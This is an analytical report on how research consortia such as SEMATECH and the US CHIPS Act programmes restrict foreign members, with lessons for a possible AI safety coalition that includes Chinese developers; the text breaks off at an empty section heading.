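# National-security limits on foreign membership in research consortia

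## How research consortia restrict foreign members, and why

A research consortium is a standing arrangement in which several firms, institutes or states fund or carry out research together and share the results under agreed rules. Chipmakers, space agencies, physicists and fusion scientists have formed them. Governments often pay part of the cost. Those that do, or that fear what a rival might learn, usually want to decide which foreign organisations may join. American officials wrote such limits in the 1980s with Japan in mind, and more recent limits mostly concern China.

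The developers of advanced AI now face the same choice. Some of them, and many researchers, favour a safety coalition in which developers, with or without governments, share safety research, test methods or incident reports, or accept common safety commitments. China has some of the world's leading developers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). No Chinese company signed. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports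 both the accord and the president's refusal.

Older consortia offer evidence on whether national-security limits rule out a safety coalition with Chinese developers, and on what is lost if those developers stay outside. Their founders have already tried most of the ways of excluding a foreign party or giving it partial membership.

### What members put in and get out

The legal definition of joint research is broad. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as published on the federal site GovInfo, covers joint experiments, engineering work and even the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information", so members need not share a laboratory.

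Members contribute money, staff time or finished work. SEMATECH, a consortium that American chip manufacturers formed in 1987 with federal support, originally charged each member 1 percent of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of about $15 million, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003). In return, members usually get a vote and early access to results. The US National Science Foundation's *Membership Agreement*, a template for its industry-university centres, provides for collective decisions, access to results before publication and a chance to review papers. Some consortia also offer the use of equipment. Natcast's *National Semiconductor Technology Center Surpasses 100-Member Milestone* lists advanced facilities and shared digital assets among the benefits of joining that American chip consortium.

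Members may also have to share knowledge they had before they joined. The regulation for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme (EUR-Lex version, 2025), requires project partners to give each other free access to any results they need for their own tasks. Partners must do the same with "background", the knowledge they bring to the project, unless they declared a restriction at the outset or the partners agreed other terms.

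Economists distinguish two things that a consortium can do. Firms can coordinate, agreeing how much each will spend on research, or they can pool results so that nobody pays twice for the same experiment. The effect of coordination depends on spillovers, the benefit that one firm's research brings to others. In the simple model that Flamm and Wang review, two firms spend $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a fraction β of each firm's spending also benefits the other. Firm 1 then has the use of

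$$E_1 = H_1 + \beta H_2$$

worth of research. At β = 0 nothing spills over; at β = 1 the competitor gains as much as the firm that paid. When β is high, firms that act alone spend too little, because competitors collect much of the gain, and a joint decision raises the total. When β is low, a joint decision lowers it. A joint venture that opens every result to both firms pushes β to 1. It produces more usable research than any other arrangement if the members commit to funding it, and less than any other if each can contribute as little as it likes.

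These models generally assume that every firm joins, so they are of little use for studying exclusion. In practice, non-members pay no dues but still get some of the benefit. Flamm and Wang describe a 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan, who tracked share prices around SEMATECH's technical announcements and found some evidence that non-members gained as well. A consortium that excludes a firm therefore loses all of that firm's contribution but only partly prevents it from learning from the research.

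### Why governments keep foreign members out

Official texts tend not to distinguish between three motives for restricting foreign membership. A government may want to keep knowledge from a military rival, protect its own industry's commercial lead, or keep public money at home so that the taxpayers who paid for a technology also get the jobs it creates.

SEMATECH mixed security and commercial motives from the start. A 1987 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, treated the decline of American chipmakers as a possible national-security issue, and the Defense Department later paid half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget. But the threat was commercial competition from Japan, a military ally, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away NEC, a Japanese chipmaker with a plant in the United States.

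Some limits on foreign members are meant to keep public money at home. A National Academy of Engineering committee reviewed the American debate in the mid-1990s in the National Academies' *Foreign Participation in Publicly Funded U.S. R&D*. It found three complaints: that foreigners took more from American laboratories than they gave, that their governments did not open comparable programmes to Americans, and that they paid too little towards the world's basic research. None of these complaints concerns weapons, but they overlap with commercial rivalry. AlliedSignal, an American manufacturer, repeatedly failed to gain entry to a Japanese government programme on structural ceramics. It also objected when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee took the Japanese company Kyocera into a ceramics project, citing a law that made foreign firms' eligibility depend on how their home countries treated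 American ones.

Current rules also combine security with economic aims. NIST runs the research programmes of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law on semiconductor subsidies, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists the conditions for admitting a foreign partner. These include compliance with export controls, the licensing rules for sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad, and a requirement that the partnership not endanger the path to domestic production. According to The Next Web (2026), the European Commission's reasons for limiting Chinese partners include research security, intellectual property and the unintended transfer of technology that has both civil and military uses.

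Consortia restrict foreign members for different reasons, which call for different remedies. If the concern is public money, a foreign partner can pay its own way or promise to manufacture locally. If the rule protects a commercial lead, it loses its purpose when the lead disappears or when the outsider has something the members need. A military concern lasts as long as the rivalry does, and neither payment nor a local factory resolves it. A rule's exceptions are therefore often better evidence of its purpose than its preamble is. For example, officials who admit a foreign firm once it promises to build a factory were probably not guarding military secrets.

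### Tests for exclusion

**Place of registration** is the easiest test to apply. Horizon Europe is open by default to organisations from anywhere, but for projects that affect the EU's strategic interests or security, the Commission can limit participation to organisations established in member states, or in those plus certain named countries. A foreign company can pass this test by setting up a subsidiary in an eligible country.

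**Ownership and control** rules restrict organisations based on who owns or directs them, wherever they are registered. The Horizon regulation permits such rules only for "duly justified and exceptional reasons" and sets no percentage threshold. The CHIPS research rules exclude a company as a "foreign entity of concern" if the government of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran holds at least 25 percent of its votes, board seats or equity.

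**Named lists** bar specific people and organisations, but they can be hard to apply. US agencies, for example, generally may not do business with "specially designated nationals", the people and organisations on a Treasury sanctions list. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in January 2024 that agencies struggle to tell whether research money has reached a listed party, because government databases lack common identifiers for matching names. Agencies also wanted more guidance on how to establish that an organisation is foreign-owned, so the ownership test is hard to apply too.

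**Tests on individual staff** are based on nationality or affiliation. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from funding bilateral work with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned entities. It did not previously apply to Chinese nationals who held no official role, but R&D World reports that universities such as Northwestern now advise NASA-funded researchers that the ban covers individuals connected to Chinese institutions. The CHIPS programmes do not restrict employees by citizenship, though they may require a security review of everyone on a project. Such reviews carry a risk of discrimination, as the title of GAO's *Agencies Should Assess Safeguards Against Discrimination* (2026) indicates.

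American technology programmes of the 1990s also judged applicants by the conduct of their home country. *Foreign Eligibility for U.S. Technology Funding* (1995), by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), explains how this worked in the Advanced Technology Program, a Commerce Department grant scheme. Every applicant, American or foreign, had to show that its participation served the US economy. For a foreign-owned applicant, officials then checked whether its home country gave American firms comparable access to research programmes, comparable freedom to invest, and adequate protection of intellectual property. The department made 15 findings on companies from seven countries, and only Japan failed, on all three counts. OTA pointed out that the Energy Department, which applied a nearly identically worded test, could lawfully have reached the opposite result.

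Vague tests deter firms that might have passed them. The National Academies committee reported that uncertainty about certification discouraged foreign-owned companies from applying to the same programme. These companies made up only 3 percent of applicants in 1994, but half of them won awards, compared with 7 percent of other applicants. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with only the strongest foreign candidates thinking it worthwhile to apply.

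### Degrees of access

Between full membership and a ban lie several intermediate positions.

| Position | What the outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Member of selected projects | Results of those projects only | SEMATECH took foreign partners into a project on larger silicon wafers, which it decided on in 1995, before it opened more widely |
| Unfunded partner | A share in the work, at its own expense | Most organisations from outside Horizon Europe's member and associated countries |
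| Contributor of components | A part to build, and the specifications for it | ITER, the international fusion project, whose full members pay largely in this way |
| Observer | A seat at meetings without a vote | Some non-member states at CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Recipient of published results | Whatever the members publish | Under NIST's rules, the ban on passing CHIPS results to foreign entities of concern covers non-public information |

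Consortia can decide separately whether foreign participants share in funding, decisions and technical knowledge. An associated country, meaning a non-EU country with an agreement to join Horizon Europe, pays into the programme, and its institutes win grants, but the regulation bars the agreement from giving it any decision-making power. SEMATECH refused foreign members for years while maintaining technical alliances with JESSI, its European counterpart. Japan's trade ministry invited foreign firms one programme at a time, according to the National Academies committee: Motorola for micromachines, Texas Instruments for atomic manipulation, and IBM for fuzzy logic. Each firm had expertise the ministry wanted. NIST applies much the same standard to foreign partners in CHIPS research, who cannot lead an application but can join one, with or without funding, if their part is essential.

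### Leakage

Leakage occurs when useful knowledge reaches a party that the members or their governments do not want to have it. In economic terms, it is a kind of spillover.

Research results can also leave a country through ordinary business. An American company in the CHIPS programmes may keep a subsidiary in China, but may not give it non-public results of the funded research. Horizon Europe's grant agreements can give the Commission the right to object when a funded partner wants to sell its results, or license them exclusively, to an organisation in a country outside the programme. Visiting researchers also carry knowledge both into and out of the host country. The National Academies committee believed that foreign researchers who visit for between three months and a year take away more than they contribute, because a newcomer needs most of a year to become useful. It believed that graduate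 students and long-term visitors bring the host country a clear net gain. The committee acknowledged that it had little data on short visits and relied largely on its members' own experience as hosts.

Members of a consortium that develops production technology get their advantage from the knowledge they share, and a competitor who learns how to make chips with fewer defects can undercut them. Safety knowledge may be different, because an accident with a rival's technology can harm everyone. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, attribute this to a clear mutual benefit and to the early devices being simple enough for American experts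 to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

There is also an economic argument for sharing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research has large spillovers and high upfront costs, so companies probably do too little exploratory research. When spillovers are large (high β), joint commitments raise the total amount of research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several regions, identifies research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that collaboration gives each laboratory a stake in the others' standards. This is plausible, but the effect has not yet been measured.

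Much safety work also makes AI systems more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, can instil any values the developer chooses. A test of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Safer technology may also encourage bolder use. American officials withheld permissive action links from Pakistan because they feared that better control would lead it to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques in time, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress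 speeds up.

RAND therefore suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and work on risk-management rules and incident reporting, where China has practical experience to offer. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of cooperation for their potential to advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or let a partner do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw. Like RAND, they find shared protocols relatively safe, but they reach the same view of one technical area, research on verification, meaning methods for checking claims such as how much computing power a developer used. Joint infrastructure and joint testing of models look riskier. Verification also carries risks, since an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works.

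On this evidence, leakage depends heavily on what members share, so a coalition could admit a Chinese developer and give it access to incident reports but not to hacking tests. Selective sharing is harder for a production consortium, because most of what it makes is worth money to a competitor.

### Questions for each case

Chip plants, standards committees and fusion reactors differ so much that comparing their membership rules takes a fixed set of questions:

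1. Whom did the rule keep out, and by what test?
2. What did the members share?
3. What did the excluded party do next?
4. Did the government or the consortium later change the rule?

Official documents discuss the third question least, though it bears most directly on whether exclusion worked. If an excluded party stays behind, that is some evidence that the rule protected something. But if it builds its own version, it may become a stronger competitor with no reason left to join.

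## SEMATECH: a US-only chip consortium that later admitted foreign firms

SEMATECH at first admitted only American-owned chipmakers. Eleven years later it was running joint projects with European, Korean and Taiwanese companies, but still not with Japanese ones. Comparing the two decisions helps separate the motives behind the original restriction.

### Founding

The 14 companies that formed SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988 were losing a market they had dominated. American merchant chipmakers, which manufacture mainly for sale, held 57 percent of the world market in 1981 and 43 percent in 1986. These figures come from *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989), the first report of the advisory council that Congress created to review the federal contribution. Japanese companies had gained most of the share the Americans lost, and by 1986 only two of the American merchant firms still made DRAMs,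 the standard memory chips used in computers. Flamm and Wang trace SEMATECH's cooperative design partly to Japan's joint research projects of the late 1970s, which people in both countries believed had done much for Japanese chipmaking.

The Defense Science Board warned in 1987 that this commercial problem was also a military one. Military orders took only a small fraction of American chip output, so the Pentagon could not sustain the industry through its own purchases. The board concluded that the armed forces would have reliable access to the latest chips only if American producers were commercially strong. It also feared that American computer and communications manufacturers would decline after the chipmakers did. Congress had still not decided whether the government should take part in Sematech when the Congressional Budget Office published *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding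 for Sematech* (1987) that September. Congress then agreed, and the Defense Department began paying half of the consortium's budget.

Members paid the other half. Dues were normally 1 percent of chip sales, but because of a floor and a cap, companies with sales below $100 million paid a higher percentage and those with sales above about $1.5 billion paid a lower one. Every member had a vote on the board.

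### An ownership test for members, plants and suppliers

SEMATECH aimed to develop methods for making chips with circuit lines 0.35 microns (millionths of a metre) wide by 1993, six to twelve months before the leading foreign producers. The best mass-produced chips of 1989 had lines about 0.8 microns wide. SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips. It built a small factory in Austin, Texas, where engineers could test equipment and learn to produce fewer defective chips, and IBM and AT&T each contributed a memory-chip design for practice. About 400 of the planned 650 staff were to come from member companies on two-year assignments, then return with what they had learned.

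The by-laws admitted only firms that were based in the United States and mainly owned and operated by Americans. The Japanese company NEC failed this ownership-and-control test in 1988, even though it had a plant in the United States. Under the same principle, a member could use SEMATECH's technology in an overseas factory if Americans owned at least 51 percent of the factory.

Equipment and materials makers took part through SEMI/SEMATECH, a separate body that accepted only US-owned firms. Its chairman sat on SEMATECH's board. SEMATECH intended to buy all its equipment from American suppliers. The suppliers could sell the resulting machines to anyone, but SEMATECH and its members had the right of first refusal.

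SEMATECH also restricted access to information. It gave proprietary material only to employees who needed it, encrypted its online data and required outside advisers to sign non-disclosure agreements. A poster at its headquarters read "Loose Lips Sink Chips". Yet SEMATECH expected to license its patents to non-members eventually. Mayer described the consortium's own purposes as chiefly commercial, with the military benefiting mainly from a stronger electronics industry. The licensing plan makes sense if the purpose of excluding foreign firms was to give American firms a head start in a business where six months counted as a substantial lead, but it would make little sense if the purpose was to protect military secrets.

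The members' business ties weakened the barrier. At least five had arrangements with Japanese firms to jointly develop, manufacture or market products, and Motorola had agreed to produce memory chips with Toshiba in the United States, Japan and Scotland. Mayer warned against exaggerating the danger, since companies can cooperate in one part of their business and compete in another. SEMATECH itself depended on its members' ability to do both.

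Even with foreign firms excluded, SEMATECH's American members were reluctant to share with one another the manufacturing processes on which they competed (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998, *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*). In its second year SEMATECH therefore turned from joint work among chipmakers to projects with their suppliers. Supplier contracts rose from roughly 20 percent of the budget in 1988 to more than 60 percent in 1991. The suppliers worried about leaks to their own competitors, so most equipment projects moved to the suppliers' premises, and the suppliers generally kept the intellectual property.

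### Foreign buyers and American suppliers

SEMATECH could refuse a Japanese member, but it could not stop a foreign company from buying one of its American suppliers. The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 gave that power to the president. To block a purchase, he had to find credible evidence that the buyer might act against national security and conclude that other laws gave inadequate protection.

The first full investigation under the amendment concerned silicon wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips. Huels, a West German company, wanted to buy Monsanto's wafer business, which was the last major American-owned producer selling to other companies and a planned supplier to SEMATECH. According to GAO's *Foreign Investment* (1990), the sale would cut the American-owned share of the US wafer market from 45 percent to 8 percent. Officials asked whether technology might flow out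 through a foreign supplier and whether SEMATECH could rely on deliveries. But they had no credible evidence of a threat, and accusing a company from an allied country of hostile intentions was awkward. The sale went ahead in 1989.

The next dispute was over the sale of a SEMATECH supplier to a Japanese company. Semi-Gas Systems, a Californian company, made the gas-supply cabinets that SEMATECH used for chip production in Austin. In 1990 its parent company agreed to sell it to Nippon Sanso of Tokyo for $23 million, after turning down $15 million from Semi-Gas's own managers. SEMATECH objected that its confidential information would reach Japanese competitors. It said it would have to find another supplier, which could cost millions of dollars and take six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Approves Sale of Key Chip Firm to Japanese* (1990). Administration officials replied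 that Nippon Sanso had promised to keep SEMATECH's work confidential and would probably improve the technology available to American chipmakers. In July 1990, President Bush declined to block the sale.

SEMATECH had also raised antitrust objections, and these got further. Nippon Sanso already owned another maker of gas cabinets, and the Department of Justice's *Summary of Antitrust Enforcement Actions for Public Release* (1991) describes the deal as a combination of the world's two leading producers. The department sued in January 1991, but a federal court refused a preliminary injunction that March, leaving Nippon Sanso free to proceed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Purchase of Semi-Gas May Proceed* (1991).

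The government was paying for a consortium that excluded Japanese companies while allowing a Japanese company to buy one of the consortium's suppliers. In *National Security Review of Two Foreign Acquisitions in the Semiconductor Sector* (June 1990), GAO told Congress that the handling of two earlier purchases had exposed inconsistencies in defence technology policy. Officials who considered a confidentiality promise sufficient for Semi-Gas evidently did not see Japanese ownership as a security threat in itself. If they were right, similar promises might have eased some of the concern about NEC, although a direct competitor would have had more to gain by breaking them.

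### GCA and the cost of buying American

GCA was an American manufacturer of steppers, machines that project circuit patterns onto a wafer one small area at a time. Steppers strongly affect how small a chip's features can be. A 1986 National Research Council study, which Mayer cites, found that Japanese firms had recently moved ahead in this kind of lithography. SEMATECH nevertheless planned to reach its intermediate target of 0.5 microns by upgrading steppers from American suppliers.

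SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA, more than a third of a year's budget, but GCA still closed. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure. The report draws lessons for SEMATECH's successor, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Critics at the time blamed SEMATECH's fixation on rescuing American companies in a global business.

Their criticism is persuasive because the domestic-supplier policy limited SEMATECH's choice in a field where American firms were already behind. If foreign suppliers had been eligible, SEMATECH could have spent the money on improving whichever stepper its members found best. But it would then have given up one of its aims, which was to keep a domestic source of critical equipment. Any programme that supports weak suppliers for strategic reasons will lose some of them, and GCA might have failed for reasons unrelated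 to nationality. The $75 million is therefore better understood as the cost of one failed attempt at independence than as the overall cost of excluding foreign suppliers.

Evidence on the other suppliers was mixed. GAO (1990) surveyed executives at 31 supplier companies. Most supported SEMATECH, but 16 were unsure whether it would significantly strengthen their industry. Many thought this depended less on SEMATECH's projects than on whether each chipmaker would work more closely with its own suppliers. According to CSIS, American equipment makers as a group did recover, matching Japan's world market share by 1992.

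### What the studies measured

The chipmakers also recovered. According to CSIS, the American share of the world chip market rose from 43 percent in 1988 to 48 percent in 1994, while Japan's fell from 46 percent to 36 percent. (Mayer gives 1988 shares of 37 percent for the United States and 50 percent for Japan, but his American figure covers only merchant firms.) Over the same period, a 1986 trade agreement stopped Japanese firms from selling chips below fair value and began to open the Japanese market, so market shares alone cannot show how much SEMATECH contributed.

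Economists Irwin and Klenow looked at the members' research budgets in a 1996 study. They wanted to know whether SEMATECH led companies to carry out research they would otherwise have neglected or mainly saved them from duplicating each other's work. On the first hypothesis, members' research spending should rise relative to sales, by up to 1 percentage point. On the second, it should fall. Leaving out some controls for the age of the firm, their model was

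$$\left(\frac{R}{S}\right)_{it} = c_i + c_t + r\left(\frac{R}{S}\right)_{i,t-1} + s\,M_{it}$$

where $R/S$ is research spending as a share of sales for firm $i$ in year $t$, and $M$ equals 1 if the firm belonged to SEMATECH that year. The terms $c_i$ and $c_t$ absorb lasting differences between firms and changes that affected the whole industry. The immediate effect of membership is $s$. Because firms adjust their budgets gradually, the long-run effect is $s/(1-r)$.

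Using data on 71 firms from 1971 to 1993, Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH had a small negative effect, of borderline statistical significance, on its members' R&D spending. They concluded that it mainly eliminated duplicate research. They argued that companies had every reason to pay for such savings themselves, so the finding did not support a subsidy.

Flamm and Wang dispute both the reasoning and the numbers. Joint planning can reduce research spending when spillovers are small, so a fall in spending does not prove that members were only sharing results. It also does not mean that the amount of useful research fell. If ten companies that would each have spent $5 million on the same experiment run it once together, total spending drops from $50 million to $5 million and all ten still have the result. Shared work can also make further private projects worthwhile by lowering the cost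 of the preliminary steps.

The data had more basic problems. Only six of the 71 firms were SEMATECH members, and 12 did not make or design semiconductors. Flamm and Wang also found two sets of results switched in the published tables and one estimate misstated by a factor of 100. They then removed the unsuitable firms, added others and extended the period to 1998.

| Data and method | Immediate effect of membership | Long-run effect |
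|---|---|---|
| Original sample, all firms equal, corrected | −0.01 (0.56) | not given |
| Original sample, larger firms weighted more | −1.53 (0.52) | not given |
| Original sample, chip companies only, weighted | −1.21 (0.52) | −1.88 (0.80) |
| Extended to 1998, chip companies only, weighted | −3.70 (1.37) | −4.00 (1.48) |
| Same data, year-to-year changes, corrected for bias | −1.02 (2.60) | −3.68 (9.46) |

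*Effects are in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets.*

The weighted estimates suggest that members reduced their research spending. But the last row uses a method designed to avoid a known bias in this kind of model, and its margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be zero or positive. Flamm and Wang concluded that the data suggest a modest reduction, that the model fits poorly, and that the result does not show whether the subsidy was justified. They gave more weight to the fact that most members kept paying after the subsidy ended. This is good evidence that the companies valued SEMATECH, but not that they valued excluding foreign firms.

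Horrigan's study of share prices, which found some gains for non-members, also compared types of member. Technical announcements from SEMATECH strongly raised the value of companies that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on specialist chipmakers such as Intel and AMD. One possible reason is that better production methods lower chip prices, which helps a computer manufacturer more than a company that mainly sells chips. If so, foreign computer makers would also have gained something from lower chip prices, whatever the membership rules.

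None of these studies isolates the effect of excluding foreigners. The rule applied to every foreign chipmaker from the start, so there were no admitted foreign firms to compare with the rest. Irwin and Klenow, like Flamm and Wang, mostly compared members with other American companies, which the nationality rule did not bar. They also measured research budgets rather than how quickly Japanese firms learned of SEMATECH's results. A direct test would need to show what members would have contributed and what NEC would have learned if it had joined.

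The closest thing to such a test is 1998, when foreign companies entered. In the weighted estimates, membership was associated with a ratio of research spending to sales that was 6.3 percentage points lower that year, compared with 3.0 points lower in 1993–97. Flamm and Wang suggest that foreign members may have brought resources that saved the American members some expense, or that earlier joint work may have put members ahead, so that nonmembers had to spend heavily to catch up. One year of data is not enough to choose between these explanations.

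### Opening to foreign companies

Foreign chipmakers first took part in SEMATECH through a project on larger wafers. The industry planned to move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which would yield about 2.6 times as many chips of the same size. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size. Ham and colleagues, who interviewed people involved, report that both companies found the cost greater than the benefit of having the new equipment first. Intel took two years longer than planned to reach full production. Developing tools for 300 mm wafers would probably cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size, and no company wanted to lead alone.

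In late 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative with 13 members: six American, three European, three Korean and one Taiwanese. Each paid roughly $2 million for the first 18 months. The project agreed on standards and tested suppliers' machines, but it did not pay for the machines' development and expected to own no intellectual property. A foreign member therefore gained test data and a say in the standards, but had little access to its American competitors' production methods.

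Federal money ended the following year, by which time the Pentagon had paid roughly $850 million in total and members had paid about the same. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) records that the Pentagon already planned to phase out its direct funding, although members wanted it to continue.

In April 1998 SEMATECH launched a broader subsidiary, International SEMATECH, to work on lithography, manufacturing methods, standards and environmental safety. Its ten American members took part alongside Hyundai of Korea, Taiwan's TSMC and the European companies Philips, Siemens and SGS-Thomson. Dunn (1998), in *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH*, reports that two other Korean firms, Samsung and LG, left the wafer project and declined to join because of financial difficulties. In 1999 the original consortium reorganised into International SEMATECH.

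Foreign companies could join SEMATECH's later research without automatically getting the results of the subsidised years. Officials in Washington worried that know-how developed with public money would reach foreign companies, so SEMATECH required foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from those years and gave them no guaranteed right to license its patents. The subsidiary also had its own board at first.

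### Why it opened, and why not to Japan

The end of the subsidy left SEMATECH freer to look for new members and gave it a reason to do so. Ham and colleagues describe a choice between cutting the research programme and finding more companies to pay dues, and SEMATECH did both. Foreign dues would have replaced only part of the Pentagon's $100 million a year, since Dunn estimates an average payment of $5.3 million per member, or about $27 million from the five foreign companies. The first foreign partnerships also began before the federal money stopped, although its end was already widely expected.

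The industry's recovery removed much of the alarm that had led to the US-only rule. It also made Congress more sceptical of aid to a particular industry. The recovery is better seen as a condition that made admitting foreign firms acceptable than as the reason for admitting them, since success alone is no reason to invite competitors.

The cost of the wafer transition best explains why SEMATECH opened to foreign firms when it did and why it started with that project. Even IBM and Intel no longer wanted to pay for such work alone, and many machines would have to work in factories around the world. Similar reasoning applied to the next step, where SEMATECH's director of lithography told Dunn that developing the technology had become so expensive that it "needs to be a global activity".

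Cost-sharing does not explain why SEMATECH invited no Japanese companies in 1998, since they were among the firms most able to pay. Japan's ten leading chipmakers sold $47 billion of chips in 1995, compared with $26 billion for the seven European, Korean and Taiwanese companies in the wafer project. NEC ranked second in the world.

Ham and colleagues think Japanese membership may well have been politically infeasible, because SEMATECH's original purpose was to help American companies compete with Japanese ones. SEMATECH's chief executive told Dunn that the European and Asian companies joining tended to buy American equipment. Their membership would therefore support the US suppliers that SEMATECH had spent years trying to strengthen.

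SEMATECH had invited ten Japanese companies, including NEC, to join the wafer project, but in early 1996 they chose to form their own consortium, Selete. They committed about $280 million over five years, more than twice the annual budget of the American-led project. By 1998 SEMATECH may have seen little point in asking again. Still, the earlier invitation suggests that the bar on Japanese firms was not absolute. SEMATECH had been willing to share equipment tests and standards with them, but the 1998 programme included research on future lithography, where a technical lead mattered more.

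NEC and the other Japanese companies spent the 1990s outside SEMATECH, but they had consortia of their own. Japan already had joint government-industry programmes in X-ray lithography and optical chips when SEMATECH rejected NEC, and Flamm and Wang say SEMATECH's example strongly influenced the Japanese consortia of the mid-1990s. Exclusion was not the only cause, because falling market share also gave Japanese firms a reason to cooperate. But it left two groups testing much of the same 300 mm equipment with different methods, which made their results hard to share.

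The two consortia cooperated on standards despite their separate memberships. From 1997, the American-led project and a Japanese industry group issued joint guidance on equipment and factory automation so that suppliers could build for both markets. Chipmakers in the two consortia also agreed to accept only two designs for wafer carriers, down from ten in the previous generation. Also in 1997, the Japanese company Canon sent the American-led project a 300 mm lithography machine for testing. The project's parent had once intended to use only American equipment.

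## Foreign-entity rules in the US CHIPS Act research programmes

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 funds semiconductor research as well as factories. Its research programmes allow organisations from most countries to take part after a security review, but bar foreign entities of concern from receiving money or participating. NEC, the Japanese company that SEMATECH turned away in 1988, could probably take part today.

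A foreign partner outside that category must show that the project needs it. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, also checks how the partner will protect intellectual property and data, and may assess the risk of leakage. The NIST conditions for current awards add requirements on domestic production and domestic control of intellectual property, so a foreign partner may not be able to take the results abroad freely. The rules are looser outside the project. Participants may accept foreign money, although their senior researchers must disclose their affiliations and financial commitments. Participants generally do not have to report contacts with foreign governments, and they may do other business with a foreign entity of concern.

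### Who counts as a foreign entity of concern

The definition comes from NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a rule of September 2023 that mainly governs companies receiving factory subsidies. Any one of four conditions ties a person or organisation to the government of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran:

1. The person is a citizen, national or resident of one of the countries and is physically in one of them.
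2. The organisation was formed under the laws of one of the countries or has its principal place of business there.
3. The government of one of the countries holds, directly or indirectly, at least 25 percent of the organisation's votes, board seats or equity.
4. People and organisations that meet the first three conditions together hold at least 25 percent.

The rule also covers organisations on several lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Treasury's lists of sanctioned parties and of companies in China's military-industrial complex. If parties on either Treasury list hold at least half the votes in another foreign company, the rule covers that company too. The Commerce Secretary can add other organisations after consulting the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

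The 25 percent threshold makes no difference to a company based in China. Such a company meets the second condition even if the state owns none of it, so a wholly private AI developer based in Beijing is a foreign entity of concern. The threshold matters for companies that are registered and run elsewhere but have Chinese shareholders. The fourth condition stops those shareholders from avoiding the threshold by splitting their holdings. Three Chinese companies with 9 percent each together hold 27 percent, which is enough to exclude the firm they invest in.

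For individuals, location matters as well as nationality. Companies had worried that the draft rule would stop them from sharing technology with Chinese citizens anywhere in the world. NIST explained that the final version covers an Iranian working in Russia but not a Chinese national working lawfully in the United States or South Korea.

Some companies wanted NIST to replace these conditions with lists they could check. NIST refused because Congress had set the criteria, and said companies could find out what they needed through ordinary diligence. Another commenter thought lists were too easy to evade, since China could keep creating small research bodies that were not really independent. A third argued that the 25 percent threshold missed ways of influencing a company that do not depend on votes.

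The current funding call, NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), partly meets the third objection. It excludes "foreign adversaries", which include every foreign entity of concern and any organisation whose "actions, policies, or personnel decisions" such an entity controls. This wording covers an organisation whose head of research is chosen by a minority investor of that kind. But the call sets no threshold for control, and an applicant will find it far harder to prove that no such entity controls its hiring than to count shares.

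### The technology clawback

Companies that accept CHIPS money for factories also accept limits on their research, including research they pay for themselves. A condition called the technology clawback bars recipients from knowingly doing joint research with a foreign entity of concern, or licensing know-how to one, if the work relates to a technology that raises national-security concerns. A company that deliberately avoids learning who its partner is can still count as acting knowingly.

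The technologies named in the rule include chips for quantum computing, radiation-resistant chips, chips that process signals with light, and electronic items that need an export licence for national-security or regional-stability reasons. The Commerce Secretary can add others.

If the Secretary suspects a violation, the company has three business days to answer questions, unless it gets more time. It can contest an initial finding within 14 days, and the Secretary decides within 45 days of that finding. If the Secretary confirms the violation, the company must repay its whole award. The industry asked for the option to negotiate a remedy, which the rule offers to companies that break a separate limit on expanding chip production in China. NIST replied that Congress had required full repayment.

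A corporation could have avoided the clawback by having one subsidiary take the subsidy and another do the research with a Chinese partner. NIST therefore adds conditions to its funding agreements that let it recover some or all of the money if a parent or sister company does something the recipient is barred from doing. In such cases, NIST can also accept a lesser remedy.

The clawback is deliberately broader than export controls. Companies asked NIST to limit it to technology that the export rules cover, but NIST declined, arguing that the CHIPS Act was meant to support American technological leadership as well as to stop dangerous exports. A chipmaker can therefore lose its subsidy over a project with a Chinese partner that the export rules allow.

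### What the industry changed

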